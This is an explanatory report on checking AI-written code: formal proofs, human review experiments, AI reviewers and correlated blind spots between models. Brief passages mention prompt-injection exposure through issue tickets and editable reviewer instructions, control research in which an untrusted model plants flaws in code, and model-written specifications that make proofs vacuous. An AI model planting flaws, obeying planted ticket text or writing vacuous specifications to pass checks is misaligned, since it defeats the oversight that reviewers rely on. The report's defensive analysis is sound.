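Formal verification establishes that a program behaves as required on every input, including untested ones. It has three parts, which *AlgoVeri* (2026) illustrates with a program that searches a list. The specification states what must be true, for example that if the program returns a position, the item is at that position. The implementation is the program itself. The proof shows step by step that the program meets the specification, and a separate program checks each step. Dafny and Lean are two of the best-known languages for formal verification.

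For the invoice endpoint, a specification might begin with this requirement:

For every customer *c* and invoice *i*, if the endpoint returns *i* to *c*, then owner(*i*) = account(*c*).

No valid proof can show that the agent's endpoint meets this requirement, because the endpoint gives a stranger's invoice to any customer who asks for it. Proof is the first check in this sequence that would be certain to catch the flaw, provided that somebody had written the requirement. But an endpoint that never returns anything would also meet it, so the specification also needs to require that customers who ask for their own invoices receive them.

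How well AI does at this depends on how many of the three parts it has to write. In the DafnyBench benchmark, people supply the program and the specification, and the model fills in the hints that the checker needs to complete the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate was about 68% in the original study and about 89% for the best single model in a later one. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% for its system running Gemini 3.1 Pro.

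Writing both the program and its proof is harder than writing the proof alone. On 100 competition problems of medium difficulty, AxDafny produced verified solutions for 52. Only 6 of those passed the competition's own tests, while 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. None failed because of a wrong answer. The proofs covered what the programs computed, but the task did not require proof that they would finish in time.

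The success rate drops again when the model starts from a plain-language problem and must also write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report that their system, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on one such benchmark. They cite 5.5% for GPT-5.5 under different conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 is no longer among the strongest models, so these rates are probably out of date.

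AI can already produce proofs about real software on a large scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries. This is narrower than proving that the libraries do everything they should. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody will ever read them or needs to, because a program checks them.

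These proofs are about the compiled code, so for the properties they cover, they hold even if the compiler is doctored, as Thompson's was. People still have to trust the proof checker and its description of how the processor works.

Companies were using formal verification before models could do much of the work. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) mentions that Amazon has used Dafny to verify the authorisation logic of AWS, its cloud computing service. An error in that code could affect every customer, and the code is a good candidate for proof because it is small and many systems rely on it. But a verified authorisation system still enforces whatever rules its customers give it, even if a customer's rules allow the web server to read every invoice.

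### Can a proof replace reading the code?

The case for replacing human review is strongest when the specification is much shorter than the program. Lean-zip, a compression program that Lorica describes, has a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. That property is easy to understand, but the code that achieves it is long and intricate. A reader could miss an error in the code, and tests can only sample the inputs. An agent can also rewrite the program to make it faster, and as long as the new version has a valid proof of the same property, nobody needs to read the code to know that it preserves the data.

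Automated checks matter more as agents write more code than people can read. Anthropic argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough and software needs proofs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells models that write proofs, but its 123 libraries are better evidence than an argument.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that a proof shows only that a model of the program meets a specification. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate part of his company's code into Lean and got 16 pull requests with fixes. They accept that the bugs were real. But if a model translates the code, writes the specification and proves the result, the proof can succeed even if the code is incorrect, because the translation or the specification may be wrong. Their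 employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work, so it has an interest in specifications being difficult.

Evidence from Vempaty and colleagues supports the objection. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs using an existing method, and the checker accepted 99.1% of them on one set of problems. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs specified anything about what the result should be. For the rest, verification showed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way researchers report success, since the existing method had never guaranteed more.

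Stating a requirement doesn't guarantee that it is the right one. In one paper's example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires that the answer not be negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, a program that returns 0 passes. In the paper's own system, AI wrote the separate specification that each program had to meet, and 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Tests that a model writes for its own code have the same weakness.

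Proof checkers are software and can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that Lean has had a bug in the part that decides whether a proof is valid. The post still treats a checked proof as an important signal, but recommends further tests when AI wrote the proof. A flaw in the checker is a much smaller worry than a bad specification, because thousands of people depend on the same checker and have reason to look for its faults, while a specification for one company's invoices may have only one reader.

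The invoice proof also assumes that the surrounding systems work: that the login system identifies customers correctly and that the database lists the right owner for each invoice. If a faulty script had filled in the wrong owners, the endpoint would send bills to strangers and the proof would still be valid. In Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), Leo de Moura, who created Lean and now works at AWS, discusses reducing such assumptions with a verified software stack, in which each layer has its own proof. Such a stack still can't guarantee that people entered the right data or specified what they wanted.

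A proof can replace reading the program, but someone still has to read the specification and the assumptions. Whether that saves work depends on the program. For a single invoice endpoint, the specification is about as long as the code, and a reviewer who would overlook a missing check in the code could also overlook a missing line in the specification.

The balance improves if the company states the ownership rule once for the whole application. Duarte and colleagues studied applications with a median of 220 routes, or addresses that a browser can call. One sentence about who may see an invoice could cover all of them, including any that an agent adds later, so it is worth an hour of a senior engineer's time even though no single endpoint is. The proof would still assume that customers can reach invoices only through those routes. A change that opened the invoice storage to the internet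 would make that assumption false without changing the verified code.

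## What human reviewers catch and miss

A person reviewing an invoice endpoint can object that customers shouldn't see each other's bills, even if nobody has written that rule down. Scanners and tests can't do that, which is a strong reason to have a person read the change. But the reviewer has to notice that the access check is missing, and most reviewers aren't thinking about security when they read.

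### Review before AI

In 1976, Michael Fagan set out a procedure called code inspection, in which colleagues met to examine a program under fixed rules. Most organisations have since replaced the meeting with a lighter process, in which a tool displays the change and a colleague comments when they have time. At Google, even before coding agents, this usually meant one reviewer and a small change. The lighter process is more efficient, but *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) notes that it dropped the structure that kept inspections reliable, so its results are harder to predict.

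Modern review mostly improves code that already works. Khojah and colleagues cite a classification by Beller and colleagues in which most changes prompted by review concerned structure or documentation, and only a minority fixed faults in what the code did. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, repeat a senior developer's remark, from a study at Microsoft, that reviewers had commented on formatting and missed security problems in the same change. Review also spreads knowledge, because afterwards at least two people understand the code, but this doesn't show that review catches vulnerabilities.

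### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

Braz and colleagues measured this in an online experiment with 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users for a web service. The researchers told them to assume the code compiled and passed its tests.

The code contained two planted vulnerabilities. If a database command failed, the program wrote the whole command to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to four groups that differed only in their instructions. One group was asked only to review the code, and the other three were also asked to look for security problems. Two of those three also got a checklist,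 one with 22 general items and the other with seven items chosen to fit this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

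Of the 150 participants, 92 (61%) found at least one vulnerability. That rate overstates how well ordinary review works, because the researchers had told 117 of the participants to look for security problems. Adding either checklist to that instruction made no statistically significant difference.

Braz and colleagues say that the request made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure compares odds (catches divided by misses). Across both flaws, reviewers without the request caught 8 of a possible 66, or 12%, while those with it caught 127 of 234, or 54%. Their catch rate was about four and a half times as high, which is still a very large effect for a short instruction.

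Telling one reviewer to look for security problems worked about as well as using four uninstructed reviewers would, and it takes much less labor. If each uninstructed reviewer independently has a 21% chance of noticing MD5, the chance that at least one of four notices it is 1 − 0.79^4, or about 61%. Four real reviewers would probably do worse than that, because many lack the same knowledge. Participants who missed MD5 most often blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

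The only uninstructed participant who found the password in the log worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. Others said they had concentrated on readability or design, or had overlooked the line. Reviewers can spot MD5 by name, but to find the log flaw they have to work out what the failed command contains. The flaw in the invoice endpoint is even harder to notice because it is a missing check. I expect an uninstructed reviewer's chance of catching it to be closer to 3% than to 21%, though the experiment didn't test this kind of flaw.

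Colleagues on a real team might do better than the experiment's participants, who had no stake in the code and had never seen the project. But the flaws were well known and undisguised, and two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both. An attacker would hide a planted defect more carefully. Asking reviewers to look for security problems may also produce more false alarms, which Braz and colleagues did not measure. They counted only catches, and every participant reviewed flawed code.

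At these rates, uninstructed reviewers would catch about 5 of the 40 flawed changes in the earlier example of 1,000, and instructed reviewers would catch about 22. At the rates measured on AI-written samples, CodeQL would catch 14 and Semgrep 22. The reviewers and scanners were tested on different flaws, so these figures can't be used to rank people against scanners, but they suggest that an ordinary human approval is weak evidence of security.

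Reviewers may not realise how rarely they think about security. When Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 practitioners what they look for in a review, only 9 mentioned it. Once the survey had raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it.

### Catch rates for AI-written code

It is hard to find published experiments that measure how often reviewers catch flaws in AI-written pull requests. The blind review by open-source maintainers measured how many AI-written changes the maintainers would reject, but not how many flaws they missed. Khojah and colleagues didn't measure missed flaws either.

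In the closest recent experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a suggested code revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the revision was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, as in some of the other labelling experiments.

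The researchers were testing the label, so that result doesn't mean AI-written code is as easy to review as human-written code. If agents write more complex code than people do, reviewers could miss more of its flaws even if they treat both sources alike. For now, a company has to extrapolate from experiments like the one by Braz and colleagues, or plant harmless test flaws in its own review exercises and count how many its reviewers find.

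### How people review agents' pull requests

The public record shows who commented on a change, but not what they caught. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review on 61.4% of them, comments from AI reviewers alone on 22.7%, and visible human participation on 15.9%. Among the pull requests with any review, 58.8% had only AI reviewers, 31.1% had both AI and human reviewers, and 10.1% had only humans.

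The low overall figure depends a lot on which projects the agents' pull requests came from. In projects that had both kinds of pull request in the data, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the human ones. In the remaining projects, the paper's counts imply that people took part in only about 10% of the agents' pull requests. The low overall figure therefore doesn't show that people give agents' code less attention than each other's.

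Reviewers' behavior differed more. In the shared projects, 25.2% of the reviewed human pull requests had only human reviewers, compared with 8.1% of the reviewed agent pull requests. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% of those on human-written changes. Reviewers can give such instructions after reading a change carefully or instead of doing so.

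Some of the 61.4% may have had a careful human reader who pressed "Merge" without leaving a comment. The 15.9% isn't a reliable minimum either, because someone can tell a bot to rerun the tests without opening the code. Duma and colleagues also counted short remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as human review. They didn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes or measure whether any of the reviews worked. A company that wants evidence of human review therefore has to ask reviewers to record what they checked.

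### What evidence reviewers say they want

Reviewers say they are much stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 such changes. They reported the results in two papers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Each participant answered similar questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

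| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it and records the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

More participants said they run or inspect tests to check difficult logic in AI-written changes (65.0%) than in human-written ones (52.1%), but they were less willing to treat passing tests as sufficient for AI-written changes. This makes sense when the same agent may have written both the code and the tests.

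When a change was written by AI rather than a human, reviewers' willingness to accept it without further explanation fell most for refactoring, which means reorganising code without altering what it does. If the automated checks passed, 52.3% would probably accept a human-written refactoring, but only 19.7% would accept an AI-written one. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%. Few reviewers would accept even human-written changes to that code without an explanation, so the figure could not fall much further.

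The survey probably exaggerates how differently reviewers treat human-written and AI-written changes in practice. It asked each question about human-written changes first, with the AI version on the same page, which encourages respondents to contrast the two. Braz and Bacchelli's survey and the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues also suggest that reviewers misjudge their own habits. The paired answers are better evidence of what reviewers think a careful approval requires than of how often they give one.

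### Who bears the cost

An agent can write a change in minutes, but someone still has to check that it is right. In the survey, 77.8% of participants said that the number of pull requests needing review had grown since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. One complained that it feels unfair when a change saves its author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour.

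Rahman and colleagues call this transferred work "reviewability debt". It arises when a pull request looks complete, but its author hasn't explained the reason for it, checked that it works or accepted responsibility for maintaining it. The reviewer then has to do that work or send the change back. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations from code repositories by Zhong and colleagues, which offers some support. People went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code, which fits the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found in company records.

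Reviewers postpone or skip some AI-written pull requests to protect their time. The most common reason, selected by 64.9%, was a vague, generic description. Very large changes that the author hadn't divided up and missing tests were each selected by about half. When reviewers suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output with little thought, 55.6% wanted the newcomer to show that they understood the change before it was reviewed.

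Some of the burden therefore falls on newcomers, including those who did the work properly. Rahman and colleagues cite Afroz and colleagues' study of 294 projects, which estimated that projects merged an 18% smaller share of one-time contributors' changes than they otherwise would have. Reviewers may also teach less. For AI-written changes, participants gave higher priority to running the code and lower priority to writing feedback and considering the design. If they actually work this way, review could do less to improve code structure and shared understanding, which used to be its most dependable benefits.

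### Why reviews fail and what might help

A reviewer with six hours and 12 changes can spend half an hour on each. If agents double the number of changes, that falls to 15 minutes. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who spent longer were more likely to find the password in the log, although the link was not statistically significant for MD5. Survey participants suggested limiting how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open, or requiring a discussion before anyone submits one. Neither Rahman paper tests these rules, but they would reduce the queue without dropping mandatory human review.

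**Size and complexity.** Controlled experiments have found that reviewers are more effective on smaller changes, so this remedy has better support, though not specifically for agents' work. Claude Code's pull requests leave plenty of room for it, since the median one in Kraishan's data was more than nine times as long as the median human one. But splitting a 500-line change into ten parts still leaves 500 lines to read, and a careless split could separate the invoice endpoint from the storage permission that makes it dangerous. Simpler code may also help, because complexity led reviewers to accept more incorrect revisions.

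**Plausible-looking code.** Of the 158 survey participants who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. The developer who requested the code may have missed the error before the reviewer saw it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. Nearly all had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read less carefully reported this more often and were more likely to accept code because it "looks right", but a correlation between self-reports doesn't establish the cause.

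The best-tested remedy is to ask reviewers to look for security problems. A company can add that request to its review form with little effort. A similar request for secure code improved most of the agents tested by Wu and colleagues. However, participants in the review experiment saw the request once, and reviewers may soon stop noticing a line that appears on every form. The request also can't help reviewers who don't know that MD5 is unsafe. A scanner can flag MD5 by name, which leaves reviewers more time for questions such as who should be able to see an invoice.

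Missing context was the most common difficulty in the survey, mentioned by 41% of those who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve. A pull request shows the changed lines, but the reason they are wrong may be in another file or an unwritten business rule. One participant in the experiment by Braz and colleagues missed the use of MD5 after assuming that another part of the program could set the method. Attaching the original request or prompt may help, but the eye-tracking study didn't measure whether it leads reviewers to find more flaws.

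**Unclear responsibility.** Three of the uninstructed participants who missed MD5 said finding it wasn't their job, and one expected a separate security assessment. Coding agents make it easier to assume this, because the requester may rely on the reviewer to read the change while the reviewer assumes the requester already has. In the survey, 29.3% said unclear ownership would make them stop reviewing an AI-written change, twice the share who said so about human-written changes.

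Participants also wanted submitters to state that they can explain and maintain the change. Rahman and colleagues present such remedies as proposals, without evidence that they improve decisions. A required statement could become another box people tick without reading. A reviewer can test the statement by asking the submitter why the endpoint doesn't check who owns the invoice. It is better to ask in a live conversation, because in a written thread the submitter can have the agent write the answer.

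## What AI reviewers catch and miss

Human reviewers run short of time as agents write more code. AI reviewers can help because they usually start within minutes and can look at every pull request. In one benchmark, however, the best ones found only about a third of the known defects. A company that uses an AI reviewer therefore needs to know which defects the reviewer tends to miss, and whether the model that wrote the code would miss them too.

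### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer receives the changed lines and can usually read the rest of the codebase. According to Anthropic's product documentation page *Code Review*, the company's reviewer runs several agents at once, each looking for a different kind of problem. It then checks each suspected bug against what the code does to remove false alarms, drops duplicates, ranks the remaining findings and posts them next to the relevant lines. It labels findings "important" for bugs to fix before merging, "nit" for minor issues, and "pre-existing" for bugs that were there before the change. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

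GitHub's Copilot reviewer also reads the whole codebase for context and can look things up in connected systems such as a team's issue tracker. Access to the tracker could help with the missing context that human reviewers complain about, because Copilot can compare the change with the original request. It also exposes Copilot to any hostile instructions in a ticket. GitHub estimates that a "Lite" review costs $0.05 to $1 and a "Balanced" one, which uses a model that reasons for longer, $0.25 to $5.

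Both products follow written instructions stored with the code. Anthropic's sample instructions require database queries to be limited to the requesting customer's account. That one-line rule would direct the reviewer to the missing ownership check on the invoice endpoint. Copilot reads its instructions from the branch under review so that developers can try out changes to them. A company should therefore require a person to approve any edit to those files, as it would for test settings.

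Anthropic's reviewer only comments. Its result always appears as "neutral", which never stops a merge, but a company can write its own gate that counts the important findings and blocks the change. Copilot also comments by default. It can pass a suggestion to a coding agent, which opens a pull request with the fix, and companies can let Copilot approve changes.

An AI reviewer may post no findings because it didn't review the code. When Anthropic's reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the result is still "neutral" and the service doesn't retry automatically. Copilot skips files that list a program's packages, which is where an invented package name would appear, so a company needs to check those files separately. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a fault that let a cancelled review count as completed. A gate should therefore require a successful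 run and a readable verdict, and treat anything else as no review.

### What running the code adds

A reviewer that only reads code has to predict what the code will do. One that can also run the code in an isolated environment can check the invoice endpoint for the flaw with the two-customer test, provided it generates a test that uses a second account.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the evidence running a program can provide, such as logs, a trace of what the program did, and the pages it displayed. It also warns against relying on a single run, because some programs pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next.

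Reliable test results can make even weak reviewers much more useful. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested six models that could accept, reject or abstain on patches from coding agents. When given results from the official tests, five of the six caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches. When given unchecked evidence from the agent's own run, reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more good patches. The improvement with official tests is an upper limit, because the researchers also used test runs to decide which patches were correct.

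*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers that couldn't run code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution and returned it either unchanged or revised. Hidden tests graded each solution before and after review.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
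|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 made Claude's work worse because it sometimes replaced a working solution with a new one that failed. The reviewer had to submit a whole program and couldn't just leave a comment, which encouraged this. The gains for GPT-5.5's work overstate how well reviewers find bugs, because at least one "fix" only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program. Claude working alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, so choosing the better writer helped at least as much as adding a review.

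Newer models have replaced both of these, and contest problems are much simpler than changes to a large codebase. But any reviewer that repairs code can break it, whereas a mistaken comment does harm only if somebody acts on it. A company that allows repairs should therefore rerun all the checks on the repaired version.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measures catch rates on 584 pull requests with known defects. The best systems found about a third of them. If that rate applied to the earlier example of 1,000 changes with 40 flawed ones, an AI reviewer would catch about 13, close to CodeQL's 14. The comparison is rough because the tests used different flaws.

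Two of the three systems tested in the benchmark couldn't run code or use tools, so current products may do better. But the result may also be too high, because an AI model had removed defects that it judged a reviewer couldn't detect, and a person might have caught some of them.

The benchmark also shows that useful comments are poor evidence of a high catch rate. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects. A reviewer can get both results by commenting only on obvious problems. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that developers can give in Anthropic's product don't measure missed defects either, because they only cover comments the reviewer made.

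Results also vary widely with the test. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scored five models on 150 samples using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of defects found with the share of findings that are correct. The score was 0.847 on artificial examples and 0.066 on real pull requests. Scoring may explain part of the drop, since nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real pull request, so a correct comment can be counted as a false alarm. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of planted defects. As with a scanner, a company therefore needs to test a reviewer on its own past changes.

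People and AI reviewers also find different issues. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) reports that existing AI reviewers, even with their results combined, find about 40% of the issues that people identify. This figure doesn't measure how many real problems the AI reviewers found that people missed.

Giving a human reviewer an AI review doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The AI comments drew their attention to particular places in the code, which helps only if the serious problems are there. A team could avoid this by having the reviewer read the change before opening the AI comments, though the study as described didn't test that order.

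### What developers do with the comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025, counting only comments attached to particular lines of code. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers did that too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Such questions can reveal a misunderstood request, so AI reviewers are less likely to uncover one if they rarely ask.

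Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people, which is roughly 14,500 from each group. About 5,500 of the adopted AI suggestions were about defects, compared with about 330 of those from people. That comparison understates what people contributed, because they often describe a defect in words without writing the replacement code. The low adoption rate for AI suggestions mainly reflects how many developers had to sort through, and many of the ones they kept were useful.

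The adoption rate also undercounts useful comments, because developers sometimes reject a suggestion but fix the problem it identified in a different way. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply and found that this happened in 24.0% of cases. In another 28.7%, the suggested code was wrong.

Adopted AI suggestions also left the code slightly more complex. The study measured this partly by counting the separate paths a program can take, a number that rises with each added condition. An adopted AI suggestion added 0.044 paths on average, or about one for every 23 suggestions, while an adopted human suggestion removed 0.063. The difference is statistically significant but small. Extra complexity also isn't always bad, since adding the missing ownership check to the invoice endpoint would increase the count too.

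*CRJudgeBench* cites a separate study of 31,073 CodeRabbit reviews and developers' responses to them. Developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews, mostly because the comments were false alarms, repeated something already known, or asked for changes outside the scope of the work. The products have changed since then, but a developer who has to dismiss more than half of an AI reviewer's comments has good reason to start skimming them.

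*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such noise causes developers to abandon pull requests, using 3,109 pull requests written by coding agents. Among those with comments but no formal decision from a reviewer, developers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The researchers then examined 98 of the unmerged pull requests from the AI-only group. In 60.2% of them, fewer than about a third of the comments mentioned a significant problem such as a crash, a security flaw or slow performance.

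This is weak evidence that AI review does harm. People tend to comment on changes they care about, so a pull request with only automated comments may be one that nobody wanted. The researchers identified useful comments by searching for keywords, which can miss correct comments. More than a third of the 98 pull requests had comments from a GitHub code-scanning bot, which isn't an AI reviewer in the usual sense. The study also didn't measure the comments on merged pull requests, so those may have been just as noisy. Closing a bad pull request can also be the right outcome of a review.

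Companies that sell AI reviewers publish more favourable numbers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its reviewer. The increase supports the claim that its engineers used to skim many changes, but a comment isn't a confirmed bug, and the announcement gives no catch rate. Chowdhury and colleagues quote a 2025 report from Qodo, another seller of AI review, in which 80% of pull requests received no human comments after teams turned on an AI reviewer, but this doesn't show that those changes needed no human attention.

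### When AI reviews AI-written code

AI reviewers on GitHub often come from the same product that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents between January 2024 and April 2026. AI reviewers had examined 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, and in 208,145 of those cases the reviewer and the author were the same product. Among the pull requests reviewed by AI, Copilot reviewed most of those written by Copilot, while Claude Code's nearly always went to a different product. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot now gives its own coding agent's pull requests a full review instead of the limited one they used to get automatically.

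The counts leave out AI-written code without an identifiable signature. They also don't show whether people also reviewed the code, because the researchers collected only AI reviews.

AI reviewers weren't obviously lenient on code from their own product. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left, on average, 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on that code than on code from other products. A few heavily commented changes accounted for most of that gap, and the two sets of changes may have differed. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't check whether the comments were correct, so a reviewer could have left many comments and still missed the same flaws as the AI that wrote the code.

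### Why shared blind spots matter

Suppose, as an illustration, that a set of changes contains 100 ordinary flaws and that two reviewers each miss 20 of them. The number that gets past both depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses the second also misses:

- If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the 20 flaws that the first missed, so 4 pass both.
- If the second catches only half of what the first missed, 10 pass.
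- If they share every blind spot, all 20 pass and the second review adds nothing.

The reviewers each catch 80% of the flaws in all three cases, so a company that compares only their individual catch rates can't tell whether the second one will stop 16 more flaws or none. The same applies to a writer and a reviewer, because a flaw that the writer overlooked reaches production if the reviewer overlooks it too.

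*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The correlation with accuracy is worrying because companies will want to pair the best models.

Similar results appear outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect match. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Forecasting differs from code review, though, and a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong at once.

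*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI review on 30 short pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6. A third were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude then inserted 150 ordinary errors into them. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

Even so, the two models' misses overlapped more than chance would predict, though not completely. In the mixed pair, GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all errors but 69% of those that Claude had missed. Some errors may be hard for any reviewer, which would create overlap even between models with nothing in common.

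The benefit of mixing models is also less certain than the jump from 64 to 85 suggests. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Song also couldn't verify the original records of Claude's reviews, and matched comments to errors automatically without checking the matches by hand.

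A second look by the same model can still help. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed solutions, while Claude repaired 26 of the same 33. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested also recognised most of their own vulnerabilities when asked to review their code, so a model can notice a flaw in review that it overlooked while writing. But neither self-review nor review by the other model helped much on the hardest problems. Claude repaired only 3 of its own 10 failed solutions, and GPT-5.5 also repaired 3 of those 10.

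A weaker AI reviewer can add some protection if a company has more reason to trust it than the model that wrote the code. Research on AI control looks for ways to use models safely even if they may be working against their users. In an early study from December 2023, Greenblatt and colleagues found that when a weaker trusted model checked an untrusted model's code, fewer planted flaws went undetected, though some still did.

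A company that wants a more independent reviewer should start with a model from a different developer. Buying a different product doesn't guarantee a different model, because two products can use the same one, and GitHub doesn't let customers choose which models Copilot uses for reviews. Tests, scanners and people differ more from the AI that wrote the code than another AI model does. The company can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by running both on past changes with known flaws and counting how many flaws the second catches that the first missed.

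### Why adding more agents may not help

Adding reviewers can also make each one less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, using five Claude models. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs built by teams of agents scored 59 percentage points lower than those built by a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

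Better models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of models will behave from how the same models perform when working alone or in another kind of team.

In different teams, the researchers gave each coder its own reviewer, had the coders review one another, or had the manager review everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to test the safety of the whole system. A group chat didn't reliably help either. By contrast, in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, asking human reviewers to look for security problems greatly improved their catch rate.

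Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, those three differences accounted for about 84% of the sepsis gap but much less of the gap in the news task.

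Naming one of the coders as safety lead worked better. This agent was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. Averaged across the models, having a safety lead raised the sepsis score by about 26 points over an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, the gain rose to about 32 points, and the results were the most reliable across both tasks.

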